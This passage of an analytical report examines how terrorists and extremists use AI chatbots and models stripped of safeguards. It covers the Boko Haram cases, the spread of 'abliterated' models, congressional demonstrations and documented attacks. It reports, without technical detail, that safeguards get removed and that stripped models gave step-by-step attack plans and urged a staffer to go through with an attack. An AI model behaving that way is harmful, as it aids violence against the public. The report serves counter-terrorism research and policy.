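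Wells considered why terrorists lag in adopting AI and found some of the obvious explanations weak. Many AI tools are free and easy to use, so a shortage of money or skill cannot explain much. Old, hierarchical criminal groups have adopted AI, so age and hierarchy do not prevent adoption. Ideology may partly explain the lag, because criminals have fewer scruples about where a tool comes from. Terrorists may also be content with the methods they have.

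The kind of work involved probably matters at least as much. A fraudster can write a message, send it and collect the money without leaving a computer, so a chatbot can help at nearly every stage. A bomber has to do most of the dangerous work away from a computer, so terrorists could be as keen on AI as fraudsters and still get less from it.

Neves and Klein think the gap is closing, because some people belong to both groups. They point to the Com network, a loose set of online groups where hackers mix with people who extort, harass and sometimes commit violence. Sellers there advertise AI tools to violent extremists, sometimes through giveaways, so that users do not need a hacker's skills. Most of the tools they describe are for extorting victims, finding their personal details or sending armed police to their homes on false pretences. These tools cause serious harm, but they are not evidence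 that knowledge of weapons is reaching extremists in the same way.

### What Boko Haram's experience changes

Former Boko Haram members described early training and organised units to Juelich, which counts against the sceptics' claim that terrorists adopt AI slowly. The group also kept using chatbots despite their false answers. This suggests that a quite unreliable tool can still be useful.

The testimony also fits poorly with Broekaert and Clarke's account, in which supporters experiment first and leaders approve later. In Boko Haram, commanders learned first, where people monitoring supporters online could not see them. Broekaert and Clarke caution that the small number of known plots involving chatbots reflects how little outsiders can see.

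The argument from poor internet access also looks weaker. Boko Haram operates across the borders of Nigeria, Cameroon and Chad. A faction that sends all its members' questions through one small unit needs only a few connections, even if few people nearby are online.

The conclusion that AI mainly brings efficiency is better supported than these premises. Nearly everything the former members described was an existing activity done faster or with fewer losses. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, from the Institute for Economics and Peace, interprets the testimony the same way. Armed drones are harder to classify because they were new to ISWAP but not to terrorism. A sceptic can call this the spread of an old technique, but the difference hardly matters to the soldiers whom ISWAP attacks.

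### Whether efficiency alone could cost more lives

Even if AI only makes terrorists more efficient and gives them no new capabilities, it could increase the number of attacks or deaths. Suppose, as an illustration, that a plot succeeds only if four steps do: planning, getting materials, building the weapon and carrying out the attack. If each step succeeds half the time, about 6 plots in 100 succeed. If AI raises the success rate for planning and building from 50 to 60 per cent each, 9 in 100 succeed, an increase of 44 per cent.

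The real gain might be smaller. Someone who can plan an attack only with a chatbot's help may be worse than average at everything that follows. An organisation can turn time saved on planning into more attacks only if it also has fighters, vehicles and weapons to spare. AI may also help the police. But Broekaert and Clarke are right that small efficiencies can add up, and Subrahmanian and Byman make the same point about groups that already attack often.

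Vision of Humanity reports that ISWAP's attacks in Nigeria rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, killing 384 people. Members date the group's first AI training to 2023, so the group was already using chatbots in 2024, before the rise. AI could have had a delayed effect as the group became better at using it, or the rise could have had other causes entirely. Across sub-Saharan Africa, both attacks and deaths fell in 2025. If AI is making terrorism more deadly, the effect is still too small or too local to show up in regional totals.

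## The view that models without safeguards are the lasting danger

Adam Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet. In July 2026 he argued that if the sceptics are right about how terrorists choose technology, people should worry more about models stripped of safeguards. He accepts nearly all of the sceptics' argument, including the claim that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, easy to get and simple to use. But he argues that a stripped model on a private computer has all of these qualities and is also hard to detect. The user needs no account, no company records the questions, and nobody can withdraw access.

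Hadley considers the danger lasting because nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model. He expects each new generation of models to contain more knowledge that terrorists could use, so safety depends mainly on the models refusing harmful requests. If people can remove that safeguard from any open-weight model, as he thinks they probably can, each release permanently adds to what an attacker can get.

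Hadley wants developers to try removing their own safeguards before a release and to publish the results. He does not conclude that they should stop publishing weights. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) said it was "not arguing for a ban on open models", and he values the privacy and independence these models give their users.

He worries most about people who radicalise alone online. A model may never give such a person a decisive piece of technical information, but months of conversation with it could settle a doubt, correct a mistake or make a fantasy feel like a plan. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher who has studied models with their safeguards removed, told NPR that their cheerful encouragement worries him more than the information they give. Hosted models can encourage people too, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did in 2025, but OpenAI withdrew that version within days.

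### What extremists have done with these models

If Hadley is right, terrorists will be drawn to models stripped of their safeguards. Extremists have talked about such models since 2023, and some have altered models themselves, but there is very little evidence of anyone using one to prepare violence.

The far right became interested in models without safeguards first, partly because of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it on social media. Users of the forum 4chan fed it racist material until it was denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft switched it off within 16 hours. *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Koblentz-Stenzler, 2024) describes the lesson many on the far right drew, which they call "Tay's Law": any sufficiently advanced AI will become a white supremacist unless its makers stop it. People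 who believe this regard safeguards as political censorship, and may want a model without them even if they are not considering violence.

In February 2023, Meta released a language model to selected researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on 4chan. Siegel (2023) reports in *‘RedPilled AI’* that within two weeks of the leak, users had found ways to alter the model substantially and were sharing guides. Their screenshots showed it producing antisemitic conspiracy theories. Users also made chatbots, some of them with a hosted service, that played racist stereotypes or wrote violent sexual stories. Meta asked for the link to be taken down, but altered copies kept circulating, and Meta could not switch them off the way Microsoft had switched off a chatbot that embarrassed it.

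This counts as observed use, although it is based on what anonymous users chose to post. They were making hate speech and entertainment for one another.

Koblentz-Stenzler's team monitored 4chan, 8chan, the social network Gab and several far-right publications between April and July 2023. They found users recommending ready-made models without safeguards and explaining how to make more. A few were interested in using them for violence. One 4chan user discussed what an "uncensored AI" could teach about targets and homemade bombs. Others explained how a chatbot might help program drones, and one claimed to know how to train a drone to recognise particular faces. Koblentz-Stenzler writes that far-right actors use AI models to plan attacks, but these examples show only stated interest and unconfirmed claims, and none is a plot.

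Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, complained in January 2023 that every language model he had worked with was biased towards liberal and "globalist" views. Gab later launched its own chatbots, including one that imitated Adolf Hitler. Gab hosted these models itself, and their purpose was to promote a worldview.

Extremists still used generative AI mainly for propaganda in 2024. In *Neo-Nazis And White Supremacists Globally Look To Artificial Intelligence*, Stalinsky, Purdue and colleagues (2024) reviewed activity from January 2023 to May 2024 for the Middle East Media Research Institute. They documented antisemitic caricatures, cloned voices, racist songs and translated speeches by Hitler. Some extremists had built their own image generators, while others had found loopholes in commercial ones. That October, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT, 2024) also reported that far-right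 users were exploiting AI tools to spread harmful content faster.

The leader of a violent group has recommended a model without safeguards at least once. 404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI* reports posts by Rinaldo Nazzaro, who pointed his followers to a particular model in case they needed uncensored information. He said it would answer even questions about crime, then added, "but don't use it for that of course!" Canada lists the Base as a terrorist organisation and the FBI has arrested several of its members, so his advice matters more than an anonymous forum post would. But Nazzaro had small followings on Gab and Telegram, and the posts got little response. 404 Media found no evidence that any of his followers used the model.

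The most specific jihadist case is a chat-room post that the Counter Extremism Project found in January 2026. The participant shared what was supposedly a conversation with an "uncensored" AI about explosives for an attack, and claimed that the paid version would explain how to make them. The project's *Extremist Content Online* reports that researchers tried the free version of the same product and could not get step-by-step instructions. The paid version may behave differently, so this test neither confirms nor disproves the claim.

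The participant also seems to have used an online service that accepted cryptocurrency rather than a model on a home computer. The service's operator could have kept records of the questions, so even if the whole story is true, it is not an example of the private use that worries Hadley most.

Neves and Klein found that other Islamic State supporters have asked about "dark" models, and that one recommended running a model at home. But Broekaert and Clarke report that the group's own guidance, in the June 2025 article from its Afghan branch, dealt mostly with cloud-based chatbots and cautiously favoured one from a company known for protecting privacy.

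Broekaert and Clarke also cite a study that may explain the difference between the two movements. According to the study, jihadists generally treat technology as morally neutral, whoever made it, while racist extremists distrust technology companies and prefer to build things themselves. This is consistent with the fact that most of the known tinkering with models has come from the far right.

Jihadists can use open models when they see a reason to. *AI-powered Translation* (Bolpagni, 2025) describes a video that a supporter posted in May 2025 to an Islamic State chat room with more than 10,800 users. The video's maker had used an open speech-recognition model from OpenAI to produce English subtitles for an Arabic reading of one of the group's editorials. Nobody needed to remove safeguards from this model, because it transcribes and translates speech and does not screen requests as a chatbot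 does.

### Whether anyone has built a model for weapons

Reports about "extremist AI" tend not to distinguish between models that promote an ideology, models that will answer anything, and models made for weapons work. Each kind would be dangerous for different reasons, and the evidence for each is different.

Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026) summarises a February 2026 post by Sarah Womer, an analyst who found the FuehrerLLM project at an early stage. Its makers wanted an AI system dedicated to Nazi ideology, linked to a game and possibly funded with cryptocurrency, and were seeking recruits in the United States, Germany and Argentina. The article presents the project as a warning about indoctrination and recruitment, which seems right. It does not discuss weapons or report that the project had recruited anyone.

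Fine-tuning a model on Nazi texts changes the views and style of its output but does not add any engineering knowledge. Such a model could still contribute to an attack by persuading someone that violence was justified, but that person would have to get practical help elsewhere.

A general-purpose model stripped of its safeguards will answer a neo-Nazi, a novelist or a teenager. It isn't built to promote a cause, and whoever removed the safeguards probably had no particular user in mind. Extremists can download one ready-made, so lacking the skill to alter a model is no longer much of an obstacle. Hadley's argument is mainly about these models. The public evidence that extremists use them to prepare attacks consists of recommendations, expressions of interest and unconfirmed claims.

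There is no public evidence that any violent extremist has built a model specifically to help with weapons. The Yemeni cell that Anthropic discovered was doing serious weapons engineering, but it used Anthropic's hosted coding tool.

The absence of purpose-built weapons models is not very surprising, and it is only modestly reassuring. Making a model better at weapons work requires accurate technical material to train it on and people who can recognise a wrong answer. A group that has such people needs the model less, and a group without them could easily make the model worse. A general model with its safeguards removed also offers a beginner some of the same help without any of that work.

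### How many stripped models there are

The supply of models without safeguards has grown very quickly, although the published counts are rough and measure different things. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR. The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a University of Nebraska at Omaha research centre funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, said in September 2026 that there had been none in 2023 and that there were now more than 5,000.

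They also cover only models altered by one popular method. Two academic surveys of Hugging Face used wider definitions and got larger totals from earlier data.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the names, labels and descriptions of models for words that suggest someone has removed the safeguards. After excluding image generators and other unrelated software, he was left with 8,608 entries as of 9 September 2025. The search would have missed any altered model whose maker did not advertise the change. It probably also included some models that still had their safeguards, since "roleplay" was one of the search terms.

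Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to find uncensored models that are not advertised as such. They started with 1,218 known uncensored models and mapped how other models descended from them, for example by copying, merging or further training. They then used software to predict from this family tree which of 17,104 models were likely to lack safeguards, and identified 11,598. They tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored.

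This larger total overstates the number of separate stripped models. About three-quarters of the 11,598 were compressed copies of other models, which leaves roughly 2,950. Some had never had safeguards, including the most popular one on the list, with nearly 20 million downloads. Only 548 were "abliterated", which is close to the 600 that NPR gives for 2024. Comparing the 11,598 with the 6,000 that Hugging Face listed later would wrongly suggest that the supply had halved.

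Sokhansanj found about 43 million downloads in total, while a single popular model with its safeguards intact had 38 million. His 8,608 entries were well under 1 per cent of everything on Hugging Face. Five accounts were responsible for about 61 per cent of the 43 million downloads. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because one person may download the same model many times, and a company can download it once and serve thousands.

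Nobody knows what share of this use is extremist. Hugging Face does not publish who downloads a model, and people can often download altered copies without logging in. The model can then run offline.

The purposes developers declare for their models are mostly unrelated to terrorism. Lin and colleagues sorted them into ten overlapping categories. The largest was general uncensored content, with 44 per cent of the models, followed by sexual role-play, other sexual content and sexual stories. Violent content accounted for about 7 per cent and hateful speech for 2 per cent. The lack of a terrorism category is only weak evidence about terrorists' use of these models, because the study was about cybercrime, its categories came from the developers' own labels, and an extremist can use a model labelled for fiction.

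Violent extremists are almost certainly a tiny share of the people who use models without safeguards, because there are so few of them. Their use is still dangerous, since one competent attacker can kill many people.

### The demonstrations in Congress

On 22 April 2026, NCITE let members of Congress in Washington try models with their safeguards removed. NCITE (2026) says that its students and the members asked about attacks, explosives and other violence, and that the models answered in detail without refusing. The session was closed to the public, and NCITE concealed the names of the American and foreign models it used.

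The researchers also presented the results of asking a model with safeguards and one stripped of them for a plan to attack a public celebration and hurt as many people as possible. The first refused and the second gave step-by-step instructions, according to a Politico report reproduced in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026). Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Another member, Gabe Evans, said that the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb.

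NCITE returned on 1 September with seven laptops for a larger audience. One congressional staff member asked a model to plan an attack and then asked whether to go through with it, and the reply was yes.

These sessions showed that models stripped of safeguards exist, that ordinary people can operate them and that the models readily accept requests for help with violence. Many of the politicians had not known this. The staff member's exchange is also an example of the encouragement that worries Hunter, who led the demonstrations with his colleague Joel Elson.

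The sessions did not measure uplift, and a demonstration cannot show that the answers were any good. A model that never refuses will answer a question about nuclear weapons whether or not it knows anything useful, and few people in the room could have told the difference. The demonstration also leaves out materials, which have always been a far greater obstacle to a nuclear bomb than instructions. Having to spend an afternoon with a search engine would probably not deter a kidnapper, so getting an answer in three seconds may matter little.

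The sessions also provided no evidence about terrorists. The House Committee on Homeland Security said that extremists were "increasingly turning" to models without safeguards, but gave no figures. NCITE has also said that nobody, including the police, can trace what a user asks a model running on a home computer. The company that made the model cannot, but police who seize the computer may find the model and a saved history of conversations on it.

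Hunter and Elson (2025) provide more controlled evidence in *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity*, a study of how people used AI tools to come up with novel and harmful ideas in response to a social threat. The tool with ethical constraints suppressed harmful ideas. This suggests that safeguards affect what people think of as well as what they can look up, so removing them could matter even if every fact were available elsewhere. But having a harmful idea in a study is very different from carrying out an attack.

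### What an attacker gives up

Hadley accepts that removing a model's safeguards can damage its performance and that the results are uncertain for the largest models. Sokhansanj found little sign of damage in the 20 altered models he tested, which answered most of his harmful requests. About 3 per cent of their responses were nonsense or errors, while the unaltered models produced none. He concludes that people can remove safeguards without giving up capability.

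The test does not quite support that, because it measured whether a model gave a coherent answer, not whether the answer was correct. A coherent but wrong answer is more dangerous to someone working with explosives than obvious nonsense.

Hardware is a more serious limit. The most common model size in Sokhansanj's survey was about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. A model of that size takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on the graphics card of a good gaming computer, and more than half of the entries came in a format designed for home machines. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 was now enough for this kind of work. But models of that size are much less capable than the best ones. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 350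 times as many, and is far too large to run on a cheap laptop.

This weakens Hadley's case somewhat, because he imagines a model stripped of its safeguards that is cheap, private and close to the state of the art. At present, a small model that an attacker can run at home is cheap and private but not very capable. A large one needs rented computers, which cost money and involve a supplier who may ask questions.

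Hadley replies that size is only a practical barrier, which disappears once somebody strips the safeguards from a leading model and sells access to it from a country that does not interfere. Smaller services of this kind already exist. Lin and colleagues confirmed 52 websites that used uncensored open models, of which 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Uncensored models were still rare in the mainstream market in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on a large marketplace. Customers who bought access to a stripped model would also lose the privacy that made such models attractive, since the operator could read their questions, blackmail them or be working with the police.

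People who run models at home for privacy will probably have to give up less capability in future. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one and keep much of its performance, so a home model may be able to do next year what requires a data centre today. If that happens, Hadley will turn out to have been right, but too early.

Models stripped of safeguards also have lawful uses. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter says that police could use an altered model to simulate a terrorist attack. Some people object to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask. The developer of one program for removing safeguards told NPR that such models are tools, so criminals use them, and that restricting them would leave only the powerful with unrestricted AI. These are good reasons to be careful about bans, but they don't affect how much a stripped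 model would help a terrorist. Hadley, who opposes a ban, can accept most of these reasons.

The strongest evidence against his view is that the plotters in most documented cases involving AI used hosted chatbots. Boko Haram's units paid for accounts with several large companies, although they had technical staff and foreign trainers who could presumably have obtained an open-weight model. Hosted chatbots are more capable and require no setup. Members also told Juelich that refusals and suspended accounts were manageable, so they had little reason to look for alternatives.

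Part of the pattern must come from how cases become public. A hosted service has records that the company can search and a court can demand, whereas police may discover a plotter's use of a model at home only if they seize the right computer and know what to look for. Private use could therefore be undercounted, but a lack of known cases is not evidence that it is happening.

The present preference for hosted chatbots may also not last, because it depends on those services being better than the alternatives and not too difficult to misuse. If the companies become much better at refusing violent users and closing their accounts, some will give up, and others will gain a reason to try a model without safeguards.

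## What documented plots and attacks show

Most of what the public knows about lone attackers and chatbots comes from a few dozen plots and attacks, many of them since the start of 2025. Three teams have collected such cases, but each used a different rule for what to include, so their totals measure different things. The death counts are especially easy to misread.

### Three collections of cases

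ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (October 2026) covers violent plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 in which somebody used generative AI for operational purposes. It leaves out the much more common use of AI for propaganda. ICCT first gives the number of plots as "at least eleven" and shortly afterwards as twelve. The discrepancy is small, but one case is about 8 per cent of the total.

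Little public information is available about some cases. According to ICCT, police arrested a teenager in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack with an extremist motive. Police allege that the teenager used AI in the planning, but they have kept most of the details secret. The case may count as a plot involving AI, but the public information doesn't yet show whether the AI helped.

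Twelve is therefore a minimum number of plots, and a poor measure of how much AI helped. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's annual report on terrorism, counts 45 attacks and 486 terrorism arrests in the EU in 2025 alone. The known AI cases are a small part of that activity. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) points out that security agencies often do not reveal how a suspect used AI, so the true share could be much larger.

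Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker has a wider scope and much larger totals, with more than 30 cases, at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths by July 2026. The group's press release announcing these figures, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), describes them as public cases in which AI was an operational assistant in "terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence". Mass violence can include shootings with no ideological motive. Hadley's article *Guardrails Under Test* describes the same cases only as real plots or attacks, so a reader could easily assume that all of them were terrorism.

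The press release gives neither a starting date for the 70 deaths nor a list of cases. The total can't include everyone ISWAP killed while its commanders were consulting chatbots, since the group killed 384 people in Nigeria in 2025 alone. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Falls to a Decade Low but Western Fatalities Surge* (2026) reports 57 deaths from terrorism in the West in 2025, so the 70 must include some deaths from other regions, other years or violence that the institute does not count as terrorism.

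In November 2026 the Czech news site Novinky.cz still reported more than 30 cases and more than 70 deaths (*S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*), although Hadley had predicted in July that the count would soon look quaint. Tech Against Terrorism may update its public figures only occasionally, in which case the tracker is a poor guide to how fast the number of cases is growing.

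The earliest of the three collections is a database of plots and attacks in 2025 in which terrorists or violent extremists used AI for operational planning. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025), published by Militant Wire, uses it to support the claim that such use grew. The article reports that people used chatbots to learn about weapons and secrecy, make pictures of an attack they were planning, and get advice tailored to their own situation. Clara Broekaert also co-wrote the study of how the Islamic State adopts technology.

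Broekaert and Webber describe a "notable rise" in such cases in 2025. The number probably did rise, but some of the increase could have happened without extremists becoming more interested in AI. Millions of other people also started using chatbots, so more suspects would have had one on their phones. Police learned to look for chat histories too, and an expert told a British parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that these were appearing more often in court filings and forensic reports.

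Adding the three totals would count some incidents two or three times. Using the largest as the best estimate would also be a mistake, because the collections differ in what they include as well as in how thoroughly their compilers searched.

### Five cases

On 1 January 2025 a serving American special forces soldier blew up a rented vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. Police recovered his questions to ChatGPT, including some about explosives and firearms. The local sheriff called it the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device.

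In his notes, the soldier complained about the state of the country, described his own distress, and wrote that the explosion was not a terrorist attack. The FBI treated it as a decorated veteran's suicide rather than terrorism. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already available online, along with warnings. He had spent years in the army, where he could have learned far more about weapons than most civilians know. Nothing police released suggests that he would have failed without ChatGPT's answers.

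The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025, which the FBI called terrorism, is a clearer case of extremism. The bomber, Guy Bartkus, believed that nobody should be born because nobody can consent to being born. The explosion killed him and injured four other people.

*The Radicalization Pipeline We Are Not Talking About*, a blog post by the consultancy Redland Strategies, says that Bartkus used a chatbot extensively in his preparations. The federal complaint against Daniel Park, whom prosecutors accused of helping Bartkus, describes more limited use. Investigators had records of Bartkus researching explosives in an AI chat application that the complaint did not name, shortly before Park came to stay with him early in 2025. Prosecutors said that Park had supplied materials and that the two men had experimented together.

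The Palm Springs bomb worked, so the chatbot may have given Bartkus useful help. But he also had a human accomplice, a supply of materials and months to practise. Park died in custody in June 2025, before a trial could establish how much each of these had contributed.

Three days after the Palm Springs bombing, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. He had sent a newspaper a manifesto, which he wrote with help from ChatGPT, according to DW. *AI at the Centre* (Baumgartner, 2025) says that he reportedly also used ChatGPT to plan the attack, and that OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged this by July 2025.

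Accounts of the boy's motive differ. Baumgartner calls the attack misogynist extremism because the boy wrote in his manifesto that he had chosen girls as easier targets and liked the idea of hurting them, although he did not claim to belong to the "incel" subculture of men who blame women for their lack of a partner. Cook (2026), in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*, reports that an EU document gave no political motive and treated the stabbing as nihilistic violence, or violence for its own sake. The boy wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting".

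Baumgartner regards Pirkkala as a "critical inflection point" that shows how AI can make a lone attacker more capable. That is too much to conclude from a stabbing at the attacker's own school, where he already knew the building and his victims. Teenagers have carried out similar attacks without a chatbot. ChatGPT may have helped him more with his manifesto than with the attack itself, and that help could have made him feel that his plan was serious, but this would be difficult to establish even with his full chat history.

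In Israel, prosecutors indicted another 16-year-old over an attempted attack at a police station in Tira in March 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, he allegedly wanted revenge for the war in Gaza, discussed various options and methods with ChatGPT, and then approached an officer with a knife. The indictment suggests that he used ChatGPT to choose between methods, but he chose a very simple one and seems to have been stopped before hurting anyone, so any help he got was of little use.

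The deadliest of these cases is a car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, which killed at least 10 people. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the attack. The suspects included several doctors, and police had seized a large store of explosives from the same network shortly before the explosion. A cell with educated members and plenty of material had other ways to learn what it needed, though ChatGPT may have saved it time.

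The public evidence does not show that any of the five attackers needed a chatbot to go ahead. Wells reached a similar view in September 2025, finding AI's specific impact hard to determine in the Las Vegas and Pirkkala cases and in one involving the New York subway.

### How the totals change without the doubtful cases

A list of attacks involving AI can grow quickly if it includes people who were not extremists. DW's article on terrorists and AI also mentions the man suspected of starting the January 2025 Palisades fire near Los Angeles, which killed 12 people. He had used ChatGPT to make pictures of burning cities and to ask about legal responsibility for a fire. Novinky.cz discusses the tracker alongside the February 2026 school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, which killed eight people. OpenAI had blocked the attacker's account eight months earlier, so the conversations that led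 to the ban may have had little to do with preparing the attack.

The table below lists these cases along with the five above and the Montreal arrest. It is a small selection and does not attempt to reconstruct anyone's dataset.

| Case | Apparent motive | AI tool | Deaths, excluding attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Personal distress and grievance | ChatGPT | 0 |
| Palisades fire, January 2025 | Unclear | ChatGPT | 12 |
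| Tira, March 2025 | Revenge for the war in Gaza | ChatGPT | 0 |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Belief that nobody should be born | Unnamed chat application | 0 |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | Excitement, notoriety and misogyny | ChatGPT | 0 |
| Delhi, November 2025 | Jihadist | ChatGPT | At least 10 |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Unclear | ChatGPT | 8 |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Extremist, according to police | Not disclosed | 0 |

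These eight cases account for at least 30 deaths. From what is publicly known, the soldier in Las Vegas, the Palisades suspect and the Tumbler Ridge attacker were not extremists by any usual definition. Without them, five cases remain, with at least 10 deaths, all in Delhi. If Pirkkala is also excluded, based on the EU's reading of the boy's motive, four cases remain and the number of deaths is unchanged.

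The definition of AI matters just as much. A man inspired by the Islamic State killed 14 people with a truck in New Orleans on 1 January 2025. The Middle East Media Research Institute includes this among its prominent examples of terrorists using AI, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). Broekaert and Clarke say he wore smart glasses to study the area beforehand. Such glasses have AI features, but they are also a camera, and he could have filmed the street with a phone. Adding New Orleans to the table would raise the number of deaths from 30 to 44 but would add no conversations with a chatbot.

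The press release about the tracker does not list which of these attacks the tracker includes. If all four deadly attacks are included, they account for well over half of its 70 deaths, and there are serious objections to including three of them. Tech Against Terrorism may have good reasons for using a wide definition, since a company that wants to prevent school shootings has no reason to care whether the attacker had an ideology. But a total based on that definition does not measure how many people terrorists have killed with AI's help.

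No neutral definition solves this. Cook reports that Europol keeps no statistics on nihilistic violence because definitions differ and the same act can count as terrorism or as ordinary crime. About a third of the people arrested for terrorism in the EU in 2025 were under 18, and teenagers often act from a mix of ideology, personal grievance and a wish to be noticed. Researchers could avoid much of the difficulty by publishing each case with its motive marked, so that readers can apply their own definition.

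### Hosted chatbots and the problem of detection

Six of the eight cases in the table involved ChatGPT, a hosted service. Investigators obtained records from the application used in Palm Springs, so it was probably hosted too, though they might have found the records on a device. Police have not said what the Montreal suspect used. None of the eight cases is known to involve a model with its safeguards removed, or any model the attacker ran on their own computer.

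The larger collections also seem to show a preference for hosted services, but less clearly. Broekaert and Webber refer to "freely available AI products", and Small Wars Journal describes the tools in its cases as commercially available. Both descriptions fit ChatGPT, but people can also download open-weight models for free. The 11 tools in Tech Against Terrorism's tracker could include one or two that were not hosted. Boko Haram's units and the cell in Yemen also used hosted services, so the preference is not limited to lone attackers.

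Part of this pattern must be due to detection bias, because hosted services can keep records even if users delete their own copies, while a private model may leave none.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 plotters use hosted chatbots and 20 use private models. If police discover the AI use in half of the first group and one in twenty of the second, the public record will contain 50 hosted cases and one private case. Hosted use will then look 50 times as common as private use, when it is actually five times as common.

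Extremists who choose private models may also tend to be more careful than those who don't. Someone who worries about a chatbot company reading their questions is likely to be cautious about phones, messages and purchases too, and so is more likely to avoid arrest. Court records lag events by months or years, so an extremist who first tried a model without safeguards this summer may not appear in them until 2027 or 2028.

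The lack of court cases involving privately run AI models is some evidence that such use is still rare among terrorists who get caught. Police routinely search the computers of people they arrest for terrorism, and there were 486 such arrests in the EU in 2025. If many of those people had been running models at home, some examples should have come out in court by now, unless examiners are overlooking them. The lack of cases is much weaker evidence about terrorists who have not been caught, but nothing above shows that many of them use private models.

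The bias can also exaggerate how much hosted chatbots matter. A question typed into ChatGPT is evidence of intent, so a prosecutor may quote it even if the answer was useless. Journalists are more likely to report that a bomber used AI than that he used a library. A plot may therefore become known as an "AI case" even if ChatGPT played a trivial part and the plotter learned more from forum posts, videos and friends.

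### Why deaths in these attacks are not deaths caused by AI

An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), calls AI's role in such attacks "pivotal" because it gave terrorists information that facilitated the harm. Much of the entry appears to be AI-generated, but people also infer from an attacker's use of AI that it caused the harm. If an attacker used a chatbot and then killed someone, that establishes only the order of events. AI caused the death only if the victim would probably have lived had the attacker not had it.

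Epidemiologists have a way to express this for groups of people. If some smokers would have developed a disease anyway, only a fraction of the cases among smokers are due to smoking. The same calculation for attacks is

F = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁,

where p₁ is the chance that a plot succeeds with AI, p₀ is the chance that the same plot would have succeeded without it, and F is the share of successful attacks that AI made possible.

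If AI raised the chance of success from 40 to 50 per cent, F would be 0.2. About 14 of the tracker's 70 deaths would then be due to AI, assuming each successful attack killed the same number of people with or without it. The number would be zero if AI made no difference to success, and 70 if none of the plots could have succeeded without AI. The tracker is compatible with any of these results because nobody knows p₀.

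Overall trends in terrorism deaths are not much help in judging AI's effect. Deaths in the West rose by 280 per cent in 2025, the year Broekaert and Webber saw a rise in AI cases, but deaths worldwide fell by 28 per cent, to 5,582, while chatbots were spreading everywhere. The Institute for Economics & Peace names antisemitism among the main reasons for the rise in the West. The Western total is also small enough that a single attack like the one in New Orleans can make up a quarter of it.

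The calculation also leaves out people who might never have started a plot without a chatbot. Emily Klein of Moonshot told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists, but that it can validate grievances and so move someone towards violence more quickly. A chatbot could therefore contribute to a death even if it gave no technical help. The calculation also leaves out attacks that chatbots prevented, for example because a bad answer ruined a plan or a company's records led police to the plotter.

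Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, thinks that some lone attackers now go to ChatGPT for the encouragement and advice they might once have got from a "virtual planner", a member of a terrorist group in a conflict zone who coached people over the internet. If he is right, chatbots should be compared with human coaches as well as with search engines. A chatbot is easier to find than a virtual planner and can't be an undercover police officer, but it may be less persuasive and less accurate about what works in practice.

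Dass expects more attacks to involve AI in some way, but he does not expect AI to make attacks more successful or much more numerous. The number of cases involving AI could well rise every year simply because more people use chatbots, even if chatbots never help an attacker succeed.

### Records that could show a difference

A full, dated chatbot history would be the most useful evidence about a particular attack. Investigators could compare it with the attacker's searches, messages and purchases to see whether an answer changed what he did. The case for uplift would be strong if he had been stuck for months, asked a chatbot about the problem and solved it the next day, but weak if he had bought everything he needed before he opened the chatbot. Forensic examiners could also check whether the weapon followed the chatbot's advice or an older source.

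Cases in which a chatbot refused to help a plotter would be particularly informative. If he found the same information elsewhere within ten minutes, an answer would have helped him little. If plotters often gave up or switched to something less dangerous after a refusal, that would suggest that answers matter a good deal. AI companies have records of refusals and police can find out what the plotters did next, but someone would have to combine the two kinds of information.

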